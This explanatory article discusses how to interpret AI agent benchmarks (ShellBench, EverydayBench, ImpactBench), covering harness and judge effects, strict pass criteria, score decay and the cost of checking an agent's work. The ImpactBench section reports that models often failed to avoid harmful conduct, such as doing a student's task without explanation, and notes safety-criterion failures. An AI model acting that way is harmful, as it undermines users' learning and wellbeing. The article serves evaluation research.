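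Some of this variation is luck. Each figure covers 900 attempts, and chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 4 points between the best and worst of five equally good harnesses. But Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Harness-Bench* that an agent's performance depends on its harness as well as its model. A score from one harness may be a poor guide for someone who uses another.

Scores also depend on the reasoning setting. GPT-6.2 Astra passed 50.5% of attempts at its lowest setting and 66.4% at its highest. It ranked first among models at their highest settings, but fourth in the overall average, which combines three settings.

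### A dinner recommendation that fails

ShellBench's pass rates depend heavily on what counts as success. In one task, a group needs a restaurant that everyone can reach, afford and eat at. A saved listing shows one restaurant as open, but an email confirms a private event there that evening. One booking is for the wrong branch of a restaurant. The agent must also name the files behind its decisions on budget and timing.

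Agents picked the right restaurant in 828 of 846 attempts (98%), but only 220 attempts (26%) passed. In 518 attempts, the agent's only fault was not naming the required files. Most people who only wanted a restaurant would have been satisfied with those answers.

The safety results also need careful interpretation. Among attempts that met every correctness criterion, 11.2% failed a safety criterion. But a plan could fail one just by leaving out a school pickup, and Koc and colleagues say the criteria don't measure how likely or serious any real harm would be.

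Consistency probably matters more to users than an average score suggests. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at least once in three attempts 75.1% of the time, but succeeded in all three only 48.8% of the time. Koc (2026) notes in *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* that some of this variation may come from the judge, which graded each attempt once.

### Different winners on everyday tasks

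Two benchmarks of everyday tasks ranked models differently, which suggests they measure different kinds of usefulness. In *EverydayBench*, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first, each passing 42 of the 77 tasks (54.55%), ahead of GPT-6 Astra. In ShellBench, Opus 5.5 came ninth with 47.0%, more than 15 points behind Astra.

Differences between the two benchmarks could explain this. *EverydayBench* agents mostly search the live web for products, travel plans and the like, while ShellBench agents work through a user's files. The harnesses, reasoning settings and pass marks also differ. With only 77 tasks, a pass rate near 55% has a margin of error of about 11 points.

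The best model also varied by category within *EverydayBench*. GPT-5.6 Sol did best at looking things up and Fable 5.1 at planning, while GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 tied on customised documents and tools. These results are less certain than the overall ranking because each category has even fewer tasks.

Huang and colleagues say they assess the finished work, not the user's satisfaction, but their checks can still catch problems that would matter to a user later. When they regraded the same saved answers after 30 days, the average score fell from 69.0% to 61.4% because prices, availability and other details on the cited pages had changed. Someone who waited a month before booking a recommended flat could likewise find that its price had changed or that it was no longer available.

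### ImpactBench

ImpactBench is about the effects of conversation on people's wellbeing. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, tested ten models on 809 measures of behaviour. In learning, for example, it counts as good to guide a student towards a solution and bad to do the task without any explanation. A language model played a teenager or an adult in six-turn conversations, and another language model judged the result.

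Models showed the desired behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant tests and avoided the harmful behaviour in only 53.1%. A majority of experts agreed with the judge in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed.

ImpactBench's scores include no measurements of real people's wellbeing, despite its name. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues base the measures on earlier research and expert judgement, and say that such evaluations should ultimately relate models' behaviour to validated human outcomes. ImpactBench may still detect problems that task benchmarks miss. For example, a student who gets a finished essay has completed the task but may have learned nothing, and users' approval of agreeable answers wouldn't reveal that.

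### When checking takes longer than the task

There is a good argument that benchmarks of complete tasks should predict usefulness better than older tests do. In *ChatBench*, people missed many correct answers because they described the problem badly or rejected the right answer. People have fewer chances to make these mistakes when an agent does a whole errand from their own files.

But the user still has to find out whether the agent succeeded. Suppose they check every result, notice every failure and then do the failed tasks themselves. On average,

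time saved per task = p × T − c

where p is the agent's pass rate, T is the time the task takes by hand and c is the time needed to check the result. For a 30-minute task with a 10-minute check, an agent that passes 62.5% of the time saves about 9 minutes. If checking takes 20 minutes, the same agent costs the user more than a minute. A one-point gain in the pass rate saves only 18 seconds, so an agent that makes its work easier to check may help more than one with a slightly higher score.

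This partly justifies ShellBench's rule about naming files. A user who knows which email ruled out a restaurant can confirm it in seconds, but otherwise might have to search nearly 200 files. It is unclear whether the rule makes ShellBench better at predicting time saved. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people different agents for their own errands and recording how long each errand took, including checks and corrections. They could compare how well ShellBench and an older test such as MMLU predicted the results.
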